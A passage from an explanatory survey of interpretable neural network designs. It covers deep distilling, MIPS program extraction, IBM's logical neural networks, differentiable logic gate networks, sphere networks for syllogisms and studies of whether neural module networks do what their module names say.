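A binary decision tree classifies things through a series of yes-or-no questions. Blazek and Lin gave the networks tables with a true-or-false label for each of the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no features. The network had to choose which feature to test first. The researchers then split the table by the answer, ran the network again on each part, and continued until all the labels in each branch were the same. The aim was to use as few questions as possible on average.

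The training set contained only the 20 tables in which the label is true exactly when one particular feature is present, or exactly when it is absent. The 5,000 test tables came from random trees up to seven questions deep. Blazek and Lin compared the results with CART, a standard algorithm that always picks the question that best separates the labels. On average, the ENN's trees were 0.001 questions shallower than CART's, and the gradient-trained network's were 0.794 questions deeper.

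The ENN's near-perfect match with CART follows from its training set. The 20 tables become 20 subconcepts, such as "true when feature 3 is present", and the 180 pairs of subconcepts that involve different features match the network's 180 differentiae. The SVM for "true when feature 3 is present" and "true when feature 7 is present" counts the true labels among the entries with feature 3 and subtracts the number among the entries with feature 7. The subconcept that wins all its comparisons therefore has the most true labels on its side. Every feature splits a full table into two equal halves, so the half with the most true labels also has the biggest contrast with its opposite half. CART picks the question with the biggest contrast, so the two methods can disagree only when there is a tie.

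The ENN reproduced a well-known algorithm from 20 tiny examples, which is impressive, but it succeeded because pairwise comparison is the right method for this problem. A task where the best choice depends on a combination of features would be a harder test.

### How rare are such solutions?

Blazek and Lin argue that gradient descent is very unlikely to find networks that generalise like this. To test this, they copied the ENN's weights, added random noise and trained the result by gradient descent on the original training set. They measured the noise as a percentage of the average size of the weights in each layer. With more than 1% noise, gradient descent no longer produced a network that classified all the diagonals correctly. For box outlines, the limit was 3%. On the salesman task, the retrained networks never matched the ENN, whatever the amount of noise or length of training.

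So even when gradient descent starts very close to a perfect solution, it doesn't return to that solution. This makes sense because a network that classifies the 56 stripes correctly has almost no training error left, and nothing in the procedure corrects its mistakes on diagonals.

The experiment explores only the neighbourhood of one solution, so it gives less evidence about how rare good solutions are in general. That solution is also unusually fragile because it relies on exact ties. Most rows and columns in a picture of a short diagonal are empty, so many of the ENN's comparisons should come out at 0.5. Adding a little noise to very large weights turns those ties into random yeses and noes. A network with smaller weights might follow much the same rule and tolerate more noise. In the salesman result, the ENN also needed deliberation to break ties, which the gradient-trained networks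 didn't have, so the difference can't be due to the weights alone.

### Deep distilling

In *Deep Distilling* (2021; journal version 2024), Blazek, Venkatesh and Lin automated the translation from weights to code. Their method trains an ENN and then condenses it into a program that people can read and run.

It begins by grouping neurons with related patterns of connections. It checks each group against a long series of known patterns, chooses a type of loop that runs through the whole group, and writes the shared pattern as code inside the loop. The full-size stripe network shows how much this can save. Its 784 differentiae each have a weight for each of 784 pixels, which makes 614,656 weights in the first layer alone. But every neuron does the same thing with a different row and column, so a few lines can replace them all:

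```
for r in rows:
    for c in columns:
        D[r, c] = compare(row_sum[r], column_sum[c])
```

Here, "compare" returns the neuron's output of 1, 0 or 0.5. The sums are intermediate variables, which are useful because the same row appears in 28 comparisons. This example illustrates the principle and is not output from the method. Similarly, a neuron that fires only above a threshold can become an "if" statement.

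According to Blazek and colleagues, the resulting code is equivalent to the network and usually orders of magnitude more compact. If the translation is exact, the code is faithful to the network, because it gives the same output for every possible input. Unlike the pair-by-pair account of the mirror network, the code also describes the steps the network takes, since each block stands for an identifiable group of neurons. A person can work through the stripe program by hand on a small image, so it is simulatable in Lipton's sense, which the network's 614,656 weights are not.

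The most striking result concerns cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change state over time according to fixed rules. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is on or off, and its next state depends on itself and its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, and a rule set gives an outcome for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rule sets. After training on grids from only 16 of them, deep distilling produced a single algorithm that was correct for all 256, according to *UTSW team's new AI method may lead to 'automated scientists'* (2024), an announcement by Blazek and Lin's university, UT Southwestern.

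The rule sets have a lot in common, so this is a smaller leap than it sounds. If the network receives the rule set as part of its input, which is the natural way for one algorithm to cover all of them, it only has to learn to look up the outcome for the current three cells, and that operation is the same for every rule set. The result is still good, because the method found the general procedure instead of 16 separate ones.

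In computer vision, UT Southwestern's announcement describes a new version of the orientation task. It reports that the distilled code was also accurate on zigzags, dotted lines, gradients and patterns with several lines, again after training on perfectly straight lines.

Blazek and colleagues claim that the code solved arithmetic and optimisation problems orders of magnitude larger than those in the training data. One optimisation problem was MAXSAT, where the goal is to set each variable to true or false so as to satisfy as many logical conditions as possible. Finding the best answer is intractable in general, so there was no correct program to recover. They describe the distilled rules for MAXSAT as similar to algorithms that people have designed, and at least as good. These are the developers' own results, and the tasks all have short, regular solutions.

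UT Southwestern suggests that deep distilling could eventually act as an "automated scientist" for large experimental datasets, such as those in drug discovery. This seems a long way off, because the method can only compress a network whose weights repeat in a pattern, and the pixel weights of the digit-reading ENNs follow the shapes of particular clusters of handwriting. One could still print such a network as code, but the program would be about as long as the list of weights. Networks that work with continuous values pose a wider problem. *Neurosymbolic AI as an antithesis to scaling laws* describes extracting symbols from them as an open area of research.

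### Programs from ordinary networks

An ENN isn't the only kind of network that can be turned into a program. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI Black Box*, introduced a method called MIPS that extracts Python code from recurrent networks trained by gradient descent. A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next:

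hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) and yᵢ = g(hᵢ),

where xᵢ is the current item, hᵢ the hidden state, yᵢ the output, and f and g are small networks.

MIPS first searches for the smallest network that performs the task with 100% accuracy. It then rewrites the weights in a simpler form without changing the network's behaviour, and checks whether the hidden states encode integers or bits. For example, if a hidden value is always 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7, every gap is a multiple of 1.5. The values are 1.5 × {1, 2, 4, 5} + 0.2, so the network is storing the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5. Once the states are integers or bits, f and g become lookup tables. MIPS searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce those tables and puts them into a Python loop that runs through the list.

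This worked well for binary addition. The hidden states formed four tight clusters, which MIPS decoded as two bits, one for the output digit and one for the carry. The program it produced was the ripple-carry adder, the binary version of the column addition taught in school. Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a program-checking tool, to prove that the code correctly adds two binary numbers of any length, which no finite set of test examples could guarantee.

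The adder is also evidence against the idea that gradient descent cannot find exact, general solutions. Training brought this network so close to a correct algorithm that rounding its hidden states produced the correct algorithm. However, the conditions were favourable, because Michaud and colleagues tried many network sizes and left out any task that the networks failed to learn perfectly.

MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks that remained, but its success depended heavily on the type of rule. Grouping their results by the part of MIPS responsible for each task gives:

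| Type of rule | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formula, such as the sum of the last five numbers | 18 | 17 |
| Logical formula on bits | 15 | 10 |
| Other formula on integers | 27 | 5 |
| Not expected to be solvable | 2 | 0 |

The method could extract a program for adding numbers in base 2, but not in any base from 3 to 7, and not for finding the largest number seen so far. Michaud and colleagues found two main reasons for the failures. Sometimes noise in the hidden states put a few wrong integers in a lookup table, so no simple formula fitted it exactly, even though a person could still see the rule. In other cases, such as finding the most frequent number in a list, the network stored information in continuous values that didn't reduce to integers.

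They also gave the tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, a language model current in January 2024, which wrote correct programs for 30 of them. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo didn't. Language models have improved so much since then that the comparison is mostly of historical interest. Also, writing a correct program from examples doesn't explain how any particular network does the task.

Two successors from 2026 extend the approach to transformers, the network design behind current language models, in which each position in a text draws information from other positions. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) changes the architecture to make it easier to translate into code. Some parts can only copy a number from one position to another, and the rest can only do arithmetic on a few numbers, usually two. Training gradually forces each part to settle on definite inputs instead of a blend.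 The method then tests whether each copying part follows a simple pattern, such as "take the number two places back", and searches for a formula that matches each arithmetic part. It matched MIPS on the discrete tasks that both could attempt, and also handled tasks with continuous intermediate values, where MIPS struggles. This progress came from designing the network to be readable, much as with ENNs.

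*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) works with existing language models instead. It describes their attention heads, the components that determine which other positions each position draws on, as computer programs. A language model writes candidate programs for each head, and the method keeps the one that fits best. The paper reports that programs could replace a substantial fraction of attention patterns without much change in the model's behaviour. The programs are approximate and describe only which positions the model draws on, so most of its other calculations are left as they were.

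## Neurons that compute logical operations

The methods for extracting programs from trained networks only work if training happens to produce a network that can be written as a short program. Designers can avoid this problem by making each neuron compute a logical operation, such as AND or OR, from the start.

The idea is older than the training of networks. Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2026), in *Non-Zero Radius*, trace it to 1943, when Warren McCulloch, a neuroscientist, and Walter Pitts, a gifted autodidact, compared the all-or-nothing firing of nerve cells to true and false in logic. In modern notation, their neuron outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs, w·x, reaches a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. If the inputs are all 0 or 1, it computes:

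- x AND y, if both weights are 1 and θ = 2
- x OR y, if both weights are 1 and θ = 1
- NOT x, if its only weight is −1 and θ = 0

These three operations are enough to build any formula in true-or-false logic.

Gradient descent can't find such weights, for the same reason it can't easily produce symbolic firing. We could replace the jump at the threshold with a slope, but then training might settle on weights that don't match any named operation. Even a simple neuron with three inputs, each with a weight of 1, and a threshold of 2 computes "at least two of these", which is neither AND nor OR. A designer who wants learned neurons to keep to operations like AND and OR therefore has to restrict the weights or do without weights.

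### An "and" with weights

At IBM, Riegel, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Logical Neural Networks*, kept the weights but restricted them. People supply the logical formulas, and each operation in a formula gets its own neuron. Truth values can be anything from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and AND is

f(β − Σ wᵢ(1 − xᵢ)),

where f, in its simplest form, raises negative results to 0 and lowers results above 1 to 1. The term 1 − xᵢ is how far an input falls short of being true. The neuron starts at β and subtracts each shortfall, multiplied by its weight. If β and both weights are 1, inputs of 0.9 and 0.8 give 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7.

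If we raise the second weight to 2, the result falls to 0.5, and if we lower that weight to 0.5, the result rises to 0.8. The weights set how much each input matters, but they can also change the operation. If both weights are 0.5, the formula simplifies to the average, (x₁ + x₂)/2. One true and one false input then give 0.5, although a real AND would give 0.

Riegel and colleagues therefore constrain the weights. In the strictest version, β must be at least 1 and every weight at least as large as β, so a single false input always makes the output 0. But then no weight can fall to 0, so training can't drop an irrelevant input.

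Their alternative is to adjust the shape of f to fit the current weights, which lets weights fall to 0. They claim that this still guarantees classical results for true-or-false inputs, but their formula doesn't guarantee them when the weights are unequal. For example, if an OR has weights of 1 and 0.2, and values above 0.9 count as true, the output is only about 0.18 when just the second input is true. Something like this is hard to avoid, because an input whose weight gradually falls to 0 must at some point count only partly.

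Even if every weight is 1, AND can be defined in different ways for fractional values. For inputs of 0.9 and 0.8, the formula above gives 0.7, but two other standard versions, the product and the minimum, give 0.72 and 0.8. All three agree when the inputs are 0 or 1. With the IBM formula, "x AND x" isn't always the same as x, since 0.7 combined with itself gives 0.4, and ten statements that are each 0.9 true have a conjunction of 0. A person who knows that a neuron computes AND therefore still has to do the arithmetic to predict its output.

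In the full system, each neuron outputs a lower and an upper bound on a truth value. Bounds of 0 and 1 mean that nothing is known, and a lower bound above the upper one means there is a contradiction. Given "if x then y", the network can reason in both directions, from "x" to "y" or from "not y" to "not x". Training reduces contradictions as well as errors. In one small example, the rule that friends of smokers also smoke conflicted with some of the facts, so training relaxed the rule to between 65% and 100% true. That resolved the conflict, but the new bounds don't show which friends are the exceptions.

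With true-or-false inputs, the network reasons reliably. Riegel and colleagues tested it on 14 queries about a simulated university, and it found every correct answer and no incorrect ones, as did one of three conventional reasoning programs. It also proved all 25 theorems they gave it from a standard library, after they filtered out problems with features it couldn't handle. People wrote the rules in both tests, so the results show that a network can carry out logic exactly, but not that it can learn the right logic from data.

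### Choosing one gate out of sixteen

In *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022) built networks of neurons without input weights. Each neuron has two inputs, connected at random and then fixed, so training only determines which of the 16 two-input logic functions, or gates, the neuron computes.

To make this choice gradual, they treat the inputs a and b as probabilities of independent events. AND becomes ab, OR becomes a + b − ab, and XOR ("one or the other but not both") becomes a + b − 2ab. During training, each neuron computes all 16 gates and outputs the mixture

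Σ pᵢ fᵢ(a, b),

where fᵢ is the i-th gate and pᵢ is its share of the mixture. The shares add up to 1, and gradient descent adjusts them. After training, each neuron keeps only the gate with the largest share.

Suppose a neuron ends training as 70% AND and 30% OR. If its inputs are 1 and 0, AND gives 0 and OR gives 1, so the mixture outputs 0.3. The final step turns the neuron into a pure AND, which outputs 0. The output stays the same for two 1s or two 0s, because the gates agree. This step also rounds the network's inputs to 0 or 1, as *Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) describes.

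The network loses its values between 0 and 1 but keeps almost all of its accuracy. On the MNIST digits, accuracy changed by less than 0.1%, because most neurons had already converged to a single gate. The network can still give graded scores, since each class has many output neurons and its score is the number of them that output 1.

A neuron that hasn't settled is harder to interpret. An even mixture of XOR and its opposite always outputs 0.5, and so does an even mixture of "always true" and "always false". These mixtures behave identically during training, but the final step would turn them into unrelated gates. A neuron doesn't need sixteen shares, because four numbers are enough to give its output for every possible pair of true-or-false inputs. In *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2025) cut the parameters to a quarter and reached a stable result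 in 8.5 times fewer training steps. They blame the original scheme for rounding errors and for the loss of accuracy in deeper networks.

Petersen and colleagues built a network of 384,000 gates that classified 98.47% of MNIST digits correctly, compared with 98.40% for an ordinary network with 22.6 million parameters. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, their network of 5.12 million gates reached 62.14%, while the best ordinary network without convolutional layers in their comparison reached 74.3% using more detailed colour information. Their main aim was speed, and a smaller version could classify over a million digits per second on a single processor core.

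After the final step, a circuit diagram is a completely faithful description of the network, but a diagram with 384,000 gates isn't much use to a reader. Because the connections are random, a gate may also combine two unrelated pixels. The gates don't always resemble human reasons either. In a photograph classifier that Petersen and colleagues examined, XOR and its opposite were the most common gates in the last layer, while "if A then B" was rare throughout. A chain of XORs is particularly hard to follow because changing any one input reverses the result.

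Small circuits are easier to follow. On one classic test problem with six attributes, 72 gates were enough for 97.7% accuracy, and a patient person could trace them all. Later designs also learn the connections and the cut-offs that turn numbers into true or false, according to *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026). That might make the pairings less arbitrary, but large circuits are still hard to trace.

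### From learned logic to sentences

Carrow, Erwin and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Reasoning Networks*, acknowledge that large gate networks are transparent in some sense but consider them uninterpretable in practice. Their own network uses IBM's weighted AND and OR and generates a written explanation for each prediction. It works on tables with named columns, such as the age of a house or the median income of its district.

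The network alternates layers of AND and OR, and a negative weight means NOT. Gradient descent adjusts the weights. Whenever progress stalls, the algorithm removes inputs with small weights and tries other columns in their place, favouring those that have been useful so far.

To explain a prediction, a second algorithm works backwards from the output. At each neuron, it calculates how high each input would have to be to produce the neuron's actual output, and keeps only the inputs that were high enough. It then simplifies the result, for example by reducing "x > 3 and x > 5" to "x > 5" and dropping any branch of an OR that isn't true in this case. This leaves a list of conditions that are all true.

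Carrow and colleagues give two example explanations from a dataset of Californian housing, where the task is to predict whether prices are above the median. One includes the conditions that the average number of rooms is at most 4.201 and that the median income is between 2.192 and 2.879. They find such explanations easy to interpret, but this one has eight conditions, one for each column in the dataset, including separate ranges for latitude and longitude. It also lists the conditions without the weights used in the calculation.

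They tested accuracy on 22 datasets using AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The table gives the average relative to a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees. It also compares the methods dataset by dataset.

| Method | Relative AUC | Neural Reasoning Network's wins / losses / ties |
|---|---|---|
| Neural additive model | 1.028 | 0 / 20 / 2 |
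| Random forest | 1.000 | 5 / 12 / 5 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.993 | 7 / 9 / 6 |
| Neural Reasoning Network | 0.980 | – |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.865 | 12 / 2 / 8 |
| Logic-gate network | 0.844 | 21 / 0 / 1 |

The neural additive model, which passes each column through its own small network and adds up the results, beat Carrow and colleagues' network on 20 datasets and lost on none. If the two were equally good, this would happen by chance only about twice in a million times. Carrow and colleagues are therefore too generous in calling their network statistically similar to the top three methods, which include the neural additive model. Their test did not detect the difference because it compares the two sets of scores as a whole instead of pairing them by dataset. The neural additive model is also interpretable by design, though it needed about 861,000 parameters and theirs only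 about 1,000.

The explanations averaged 14.8 conditions, compared with 21.3 items for methods that assign an importance score to every column. However, a condition with two cut-offs takes more effort to read than a single score, so the shorter list isn't necessarily easier.

Carrow and colleagues also tested faithfulness by disturbing one column at a time and measuring how much the AUC changed. If the explanations are faithful, the columns they rank as important should cause the largest changes. The rank correlation between importance and change in AUC was 0.80 for their model, 0.74 for the neural additive model, and 0.79 for the random forest explained with SHAP, a popular post-hoc method. On another measure of correlation, SHAP did better.

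This is good evidence that the network relies on the columns named in its explanations. It doesn't show whether the cut-offs are right or whether the conditions combine in the way stated, and because the result is an average over the test set, an individual explanation could still be wrong. Carrow and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the explanations on users, so we don't know whether the explanations help readers predict the network's behavior.

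### Deciding syllogisms with spheres

None of these training methods guarantees that the learned logic is correct. Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2025), in *Neural Reasoning for Sure Through Constructing Explainable Models*, do offer a guarantee, but only for syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises, a conclusion and three terms. Their sphere neural network represents each term as a sphere with a centre and a radius. If d is the distance between the centres of X and Y, the four kinds of statement become:

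| Statement | Spheres | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| All X are Y | X is inside Y | d + r_X ≤ r_Y |
| No X are Y | X and Y are apart | d ≥ r_X + r_Y |
| Some X are Y | X and Y are not apart | d < r_X + r_Y |
| Some X are not Y | X is not inside Y | d + r_X > r_Y |

A syllogism is valid if the conclusion is true whenever the premises are. The network tests this by trying to build a counterexample, an arrangement in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Take this example from *Non-Zero Radius*:

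Some Greeks are rich. No philosophers are rich. Therefore, some Greeks are not philosophers.

In a counterexample, all Greeks would be philosophers, so the Greek sphere would have to be inside the philosopher sphere. It would also have to overlap the rich sphere, with the rich sphere separate from the philosopher sphere. The network begins with all three spheres in the same place. It keeps the philosopher sphere still, moves the rich sphere away until the two separate, and moves the Greek sphere inside the philosopher sphere. This separates the Greek sphere from the rich sphere, which contradicts the first premise.

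No other arrangement of the spheres would give a counterexample. The centre of the Greek sphere is at most r_P − r_G from the centre of the philosopher sphere, and the centre of the rich sphere is at least r_P + r_R from it. The Greek and rich centres are therefore at least (r_P + r_R) − (r_P − r_G) = r_R + r_G apart, so their spheres can't overlap and the syllogism is valid.

The network moves and resizes the spheres in small steps instead of doing this algebra, each step reducing a measure of their distance from the target arrangement. If one sphere blocks another's path, the network moves the second around it. If the attempt fails, the network tries once more, holding a different sphere still. Dong and colleagues prove that this procedure will find a counterexample if there is one, so if it finds none, the syllogism is valid.

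Of the 256 types of syllogism, 24 are valid. The network classified all 256 correctly in each of nine spaces, which had between 2 and 3,000 dimensions. For an invalid syllogism, it produces an arrangement of spheres that a person can check, at least in two dimensions. For a valid one, the search for such an arrangement fails, and the reader has to rely on the proof that this failure is conclusive.

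It's debatable how much this has to do with neural networks as most people understand them. The network's designers wrote the rules for moving the spheres, and it learns nothing from data. It also takes almost 18 seconds on average to confirm a valid syllogism, which a lookup table could do instantly. It is mainly of theoretical interest because it shows that a system of continuous positions and sizes can follow logic exactly.

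In *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure*, Dong, He and colleagues (2026) extend the method to arguments of the form "A or B; not A; therefore B". This is difficult because "not A" is everything outside a sphere, which isn't itself a sphere. They solve this by drawing circles on the surface of a sphere, where the area outside a circle is also bounded by that circle.

### Could training on data reach the same level?

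In June 2026, Dong, Jamnik and Liò argued in *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning* that networks trained on examples can never match this. The original abstract drew the conclusion for supervised learning, where each training example comes with its correct answer, and a later revision extended it to "data-driven" systems in general. By their standard, "symbolic-level" reasoning requires a system to identify every valid syllogism and construct a counterexample to every invalid one, even for inputs unlike its training data. They analyse only syllogisms, but extend the conclusion to other logical reasoning on the grounds that syllogisms underpin it.

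One of their arguments is that training data can't distinguish all 24 valid types. "All A are B" and "all B are C" imply both "all A are C" and "some A are C". A language model divides a total probability of 100% among the possible next words, so it can't give both "all" and "some" a probability of 100%. But this only limits how the model completes a sentence. If we ask separately whether each conclusion follows, the model can answer "yes" to both with near certainty.

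They also argue that recognition and logic place conflicting demands on a network that learns to do both in a single process. Recognising an input well involves filling in missing parts, such as the hidden half of a circle, but a logical conclusion must not add anything to the premises. They tested this on Euler Net, which reads premises as pictures of overlapping circles. It had scored 99.8% on its standard test but scored only 56% on randomly generated circles. Repeated training on its own mistakes raised this to a peak of 97.8%. When given pictures with circles missing, it sometimes reported a relation between the missing circles.

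They also gave all 256 types to GPT-5, a language model from 2025, in four wordings. In one wording, all its decisions were correct, but 25 of its explanations were wrong. Dong and colleagues argue that training can't fix this because it stops once accuracy reaches 100%. But training doesn't always stop there, because the error E that gradient descent reduces can still be above zero when every answer is correct. Developers can also train a model on its explanations.

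The experiments show that high accuracy on a standard test doesn't guarantee correct logic, but they don't show that networks can't learn it. If a network received syllogisms in the same symbolic form as the sphere network, there would be only 256 cases, and it could memorise the right answer and a counterexample for each. That would hardly count as reasoning, but it would meet the standard. The binary adder that Michaud and colleagues extracted from a trained network is a better counterexample to the broader claim, since training on data led to a program that is provably correct for numbers of any length.

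The comparison with Euler Net is also uneven, because Euler Net has to recognise circles in a picture while the sphere network starts with statements such as "all X are Y". To reason about pictures, the sphere network would need a separate component to recognise their contents, and that component could make the same mistakes as Euler Net. IBM's logical network also starts with facts and rules that people have written, and Carrow and colleagues' starts with labelled columns. A logic-gate network does take pixels, but nothing makes its gates correspond to objects in the picture. Even an exact AND of "red light" and "car ahead" can give the wrong answer if the light has been misidentified. This becomes a serious problem when designers apply fixed rules to concepts that a network has learned from images.

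## Networks assembled from modules with named tasks

A neural module network answers a question about an image by running a short program whose steps are small neural networks called modules. Each module is named for its task, such as "find" or "count". The program fixes the order of the steps, and the modules learn from data what to do with the image.

### From a question to a network

*Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) introduced the design. A standard grammar parser first reduces a question about an image to a formula, so "What color is the truck?" becomes color(truck). Fixed rules then turn the formula into a network. The innermost words become modules that produce a heat map of where something is in the image. The middle of the formula becomes modules that shift one heat map or merge two, and the outermost word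 becomes a module that gives the answer.

For the question "Is there a red shape above a circle?", one module produces a heat map of red things and another produces a heat map of circles. A third shifts the circle map upwards, a fourth keeps the places where the shifted map overlaps with the red map, and a fifth answers "yes" if anything is left.

The modules learn these tasks together from questions, images and correct answers, without anyone programming them in. Andreas and colleagues call the names "a notational convenience", because the module for "cat" starts training with no more connection to cats than to couches. Modules specialise because the network reuses them across questions. The same "cat" module is used for "Where is the cat?" and "What color is the cat?", and finding cats helps answer both.

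This worked well on simple pictures of coloured shapes, where the network answered 90.6% of yes-or-no questions correctly. An ordinary network got 65.3% right, barely better than the 63.0% it would have got by always giving the more common answer. When Andreas and colleagues left the longest questions out of the training data, the modular network still answered 89.7% of them correctly.

On photographs, the modules alone scored 42.7%, less than the 48.8% of a network that read the question without seeing the picture. Andreas and colleagues therefore averaged the modules' answer with that of a second network, which reads only the question and can guess, for example, that a bear is brown. This raised the score to 54.8%, slightly above the best earlier system. But because the second network also affects the answer, the program describes only part of how the system reaches it.

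The parser could also produce the wrong program. It reduced "Are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" to be(people, likely). *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017) tried the same parser on longer questions about computer-generated scenes. The parser often returned a default formula, "what thing", unrelated to the question.

### Are all the dogs black?

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested whether modules do what their names say. For images, they bypassed the parser by giving the network correct programs. Their data came from NLVR2, where the task is to decide whether a sentence about two photographs is true. The program for "All the dogs are black" checks whether the number of dogs equals the number of black dogs:

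```
equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))
```

An object detector first draws boxes around things in the photographs, and the modules then give each box a probability. Suppose there are three boxes, which contain a black dog, a white dog and a black cat. With made-up probabilities, the steps might look like this:

| | Black dog | White dog | Black cat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
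| `find[dogs]` | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.90 |
| `filter[black]` | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The filter multiplies each probability from the first row by a score for how black the object is, here 0.95, 0.05 and 0.95. The simplest version of `count` adds up each row and converts the total into probabilities for 0, 1, 2 and so on. `equal` then calculates the probability that the two counts are the same:

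P(equal) = Σₖ P(first count = k) × P(second count = k)

If each count is normally distributed around its total with a standard deviation of 0.25, the first count has a 94% probability of being 2 and the second has a 95% probability of being 1. The probability that they are equal is only 7%, so the network correctly answers "false".

Now take the sentence "There is one black dog". The program only has to check whether `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))` equals 1, and a different set of probabilities works just as well:

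| | Black dog | White dog | Black cat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `find[dogs]` | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| `filter[black]` | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The final count is still about 1 and the answer is still correct, but `find[dogs]` has missed the white dog. It now finds black dogs, so the filter changes almost nothing. The training error depends only on the final answer, so gradient descent does little to favor the first set of probabilities.

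A module that receives only the word "dogs" may be able to do this because the network first passes the whole sentence and the boxes through a transformer called LXMERT, which mixes information between them. The numbers that represent "dogs" may therefore also encode "black" when they reach the module.

Subramanian and colleagues show a network that missed one of the dogs when judging "All the dogs are black" but still correctly answered "false". If `count` only added, both counts would be about 1 and the network would answer "true". Later modules can compensate for such errors, especially if `count` has access to the image. In another example, `find` gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but a flexible `count` module still produced the correct number, three.

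### Scoring the modules on images

Experts drew the correct boxes for each step in 536 NLVR2 examples. A module chose a box if it gave the box a probability above 0.5. A chosen box matched an expert's if the area the two shared was more than half of the total area they covered. Precision, P, is the fraction of the module's chosen boxes that matched, and recall, R, is the fraction of the experts' boxes that the module found. Subramanian and colleagues combined them into F1 = 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either one is low, and averaged this over the examples.

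| Network | Accuracy | F1 of module outputs |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT without modules | 71.7% | – |
| Flexible count | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Adding count | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Graph count | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Graph count, isolated words | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Graph count, pre-training | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Graph count, both remedies | 68.7% | 0.47 |
| Highest possible F1 | – | 0.89 |

The highest possible score is below 1 because the modules can choose only from the detector's boxes, and sometimes none of those fits the expert's box well enough.

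The most accurate modular network had by far the worst module outputs. Its flexible `count` module passes the visual features of the boxes, weighted by their probabilities, through a small network. The module can therefore learn to do some of the finding and filtering itself, and the earlier modules get little useful feedback.

Replacing it with simple addition removes that possibility. The total depends only on the probabilities, so the only way to correct a wrong count is to correct the earlier modules. Accuracy fell by almost three percentage points, probably because addition counts a dog twice if two boxes overlap on it, and counts twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each as one dog. The graph count learns to discount overlapping and unlikely boxes. It has fewer than 300 parameters and no access to visual features, so it regained some accuracy without doing the other modules' work.

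Isolating a module's word means hiding the rest of the sentence from LXMERT when it processes that word, so `find[dogs]` gets no information about "black". In one example, a network that processed the whole sentence failed to find any llamas in a picture, while a network with isolated words found them. Subramanian and colleagues think the first network failed because the sentence included the word "eating" and none of the llamas was eating.

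Pre-training teaches `find` and `filter` their tasks directly, using questions such as "Are there any red cars?" from GQA, a dataset that comes with correct programs and labelled boxes. The training error includes a penalty for each wrong box as well as for a wrong answer, so wrong boxes now raise the error even when the answer is right.

With both remedies, the graph-count network reached an F1 of 0.47, a little over half the maximum. Its `find` module scored 0.52 on average and did much better on common objects than on rare ones, with 0.71 for dogs and 0.05 for safety pins. The `relocate` module, which moves from an object to something related to it, such as its tongue, scored 0.21. Its targets are small, so a slightly misplaced box often fails the overlap test.

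The scores depend heavily on the scoring rules. When Subramanian and colleagues stopped penalising boxes that only partly overlapped an expert's box, the flexible count's score rose to 0.25 and the best network's to 0.62. When they pooled all the boxes instead of averaging over examples, the scores were 0.11 and 0.38, out of a possible 0.77. The remedies helped under every rule, but it's hard to say how close the best network is to doing what its program describes.

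### Scoring the modules on text

Subramanian and colleagues also tested a network that answers questions about written passages, such as reports of American football games. This network has to write its own programs. Each module spreads a total probability of 1 over the words of the passage, and annotators marked the phrases that it should select in 215 questions. The score is

−Σᵢ log(probability on the i-th correct phrase),

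so lower is better. A module that puts half its probability on the only correct phrase scores 0.69. If there are four correct phrases, even a perfect module scores about 5.5, because the phrases have to share the probability. The scores are therefore useful for comparing networks on the same questions, but no single value means "perfect".

The network trained on answers and some correct programs scored 11.2. Also giving some modules their own targets, which were numbers and dates that simple rules extracted from the passages, improved the score to 6.5. The answers improved slightly too, from 65.3 to 65.7 on F1, which compares their words and numbers with the correct ones. So on text, the module outputs improved without reducing accuracy.

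Leaving out the modules for sorting and comparison worsened the score to 8.4. For "the longest touchdown", the program should find all the touchdowns and then take the maximum. Without a module that takes the maximum, `find[touchdown]` has to return only the longest one.

Another module, `extract-answer`, skips the reasoning steps and takes the answer straight from the passage. In networks trained without correct programs, including this module raised the answer score from 60.8 to 63.5 but worsened the module score from 6.9 to 9.5. When a question's program consists only of `extract-answer`, the other modules get no training from that question.

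### Do better modules generalise better?

On images, Subramanian and colleagues found that modules that do their named tasks didn't work better in new combinations. They tested three networks on programs that were longer than any in training, had more filters, or combined two types of module that had never appeared together. The network with the flexible count tended to do best, although its module outputs were the worst. This is less surprising given that LXMERT was slightly more accurate with no modules at all. A network can evidently get most of these sentences right without following a program.

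On text, the result was very different. The training questions involved "maximum" and "greater than", and the test questions involved "minimum" and "less than". Given correct programs, the network's answers had an F1 of 32.3 without separate targets for the modules and 78.3 with them.

A likely explanation is that a `find` module that has learned to pick out the longest touchdown is useless when the question asks for the shortest, while one that finds every touchdown works for both. But the targets also gave the network extra information about numbers and dates, which might have helped even without making the modules more faithful. The experiment supports training modules on their own tasks, but it doesn't show that a better faithfulness score causes better generalisation.

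### What the score measures

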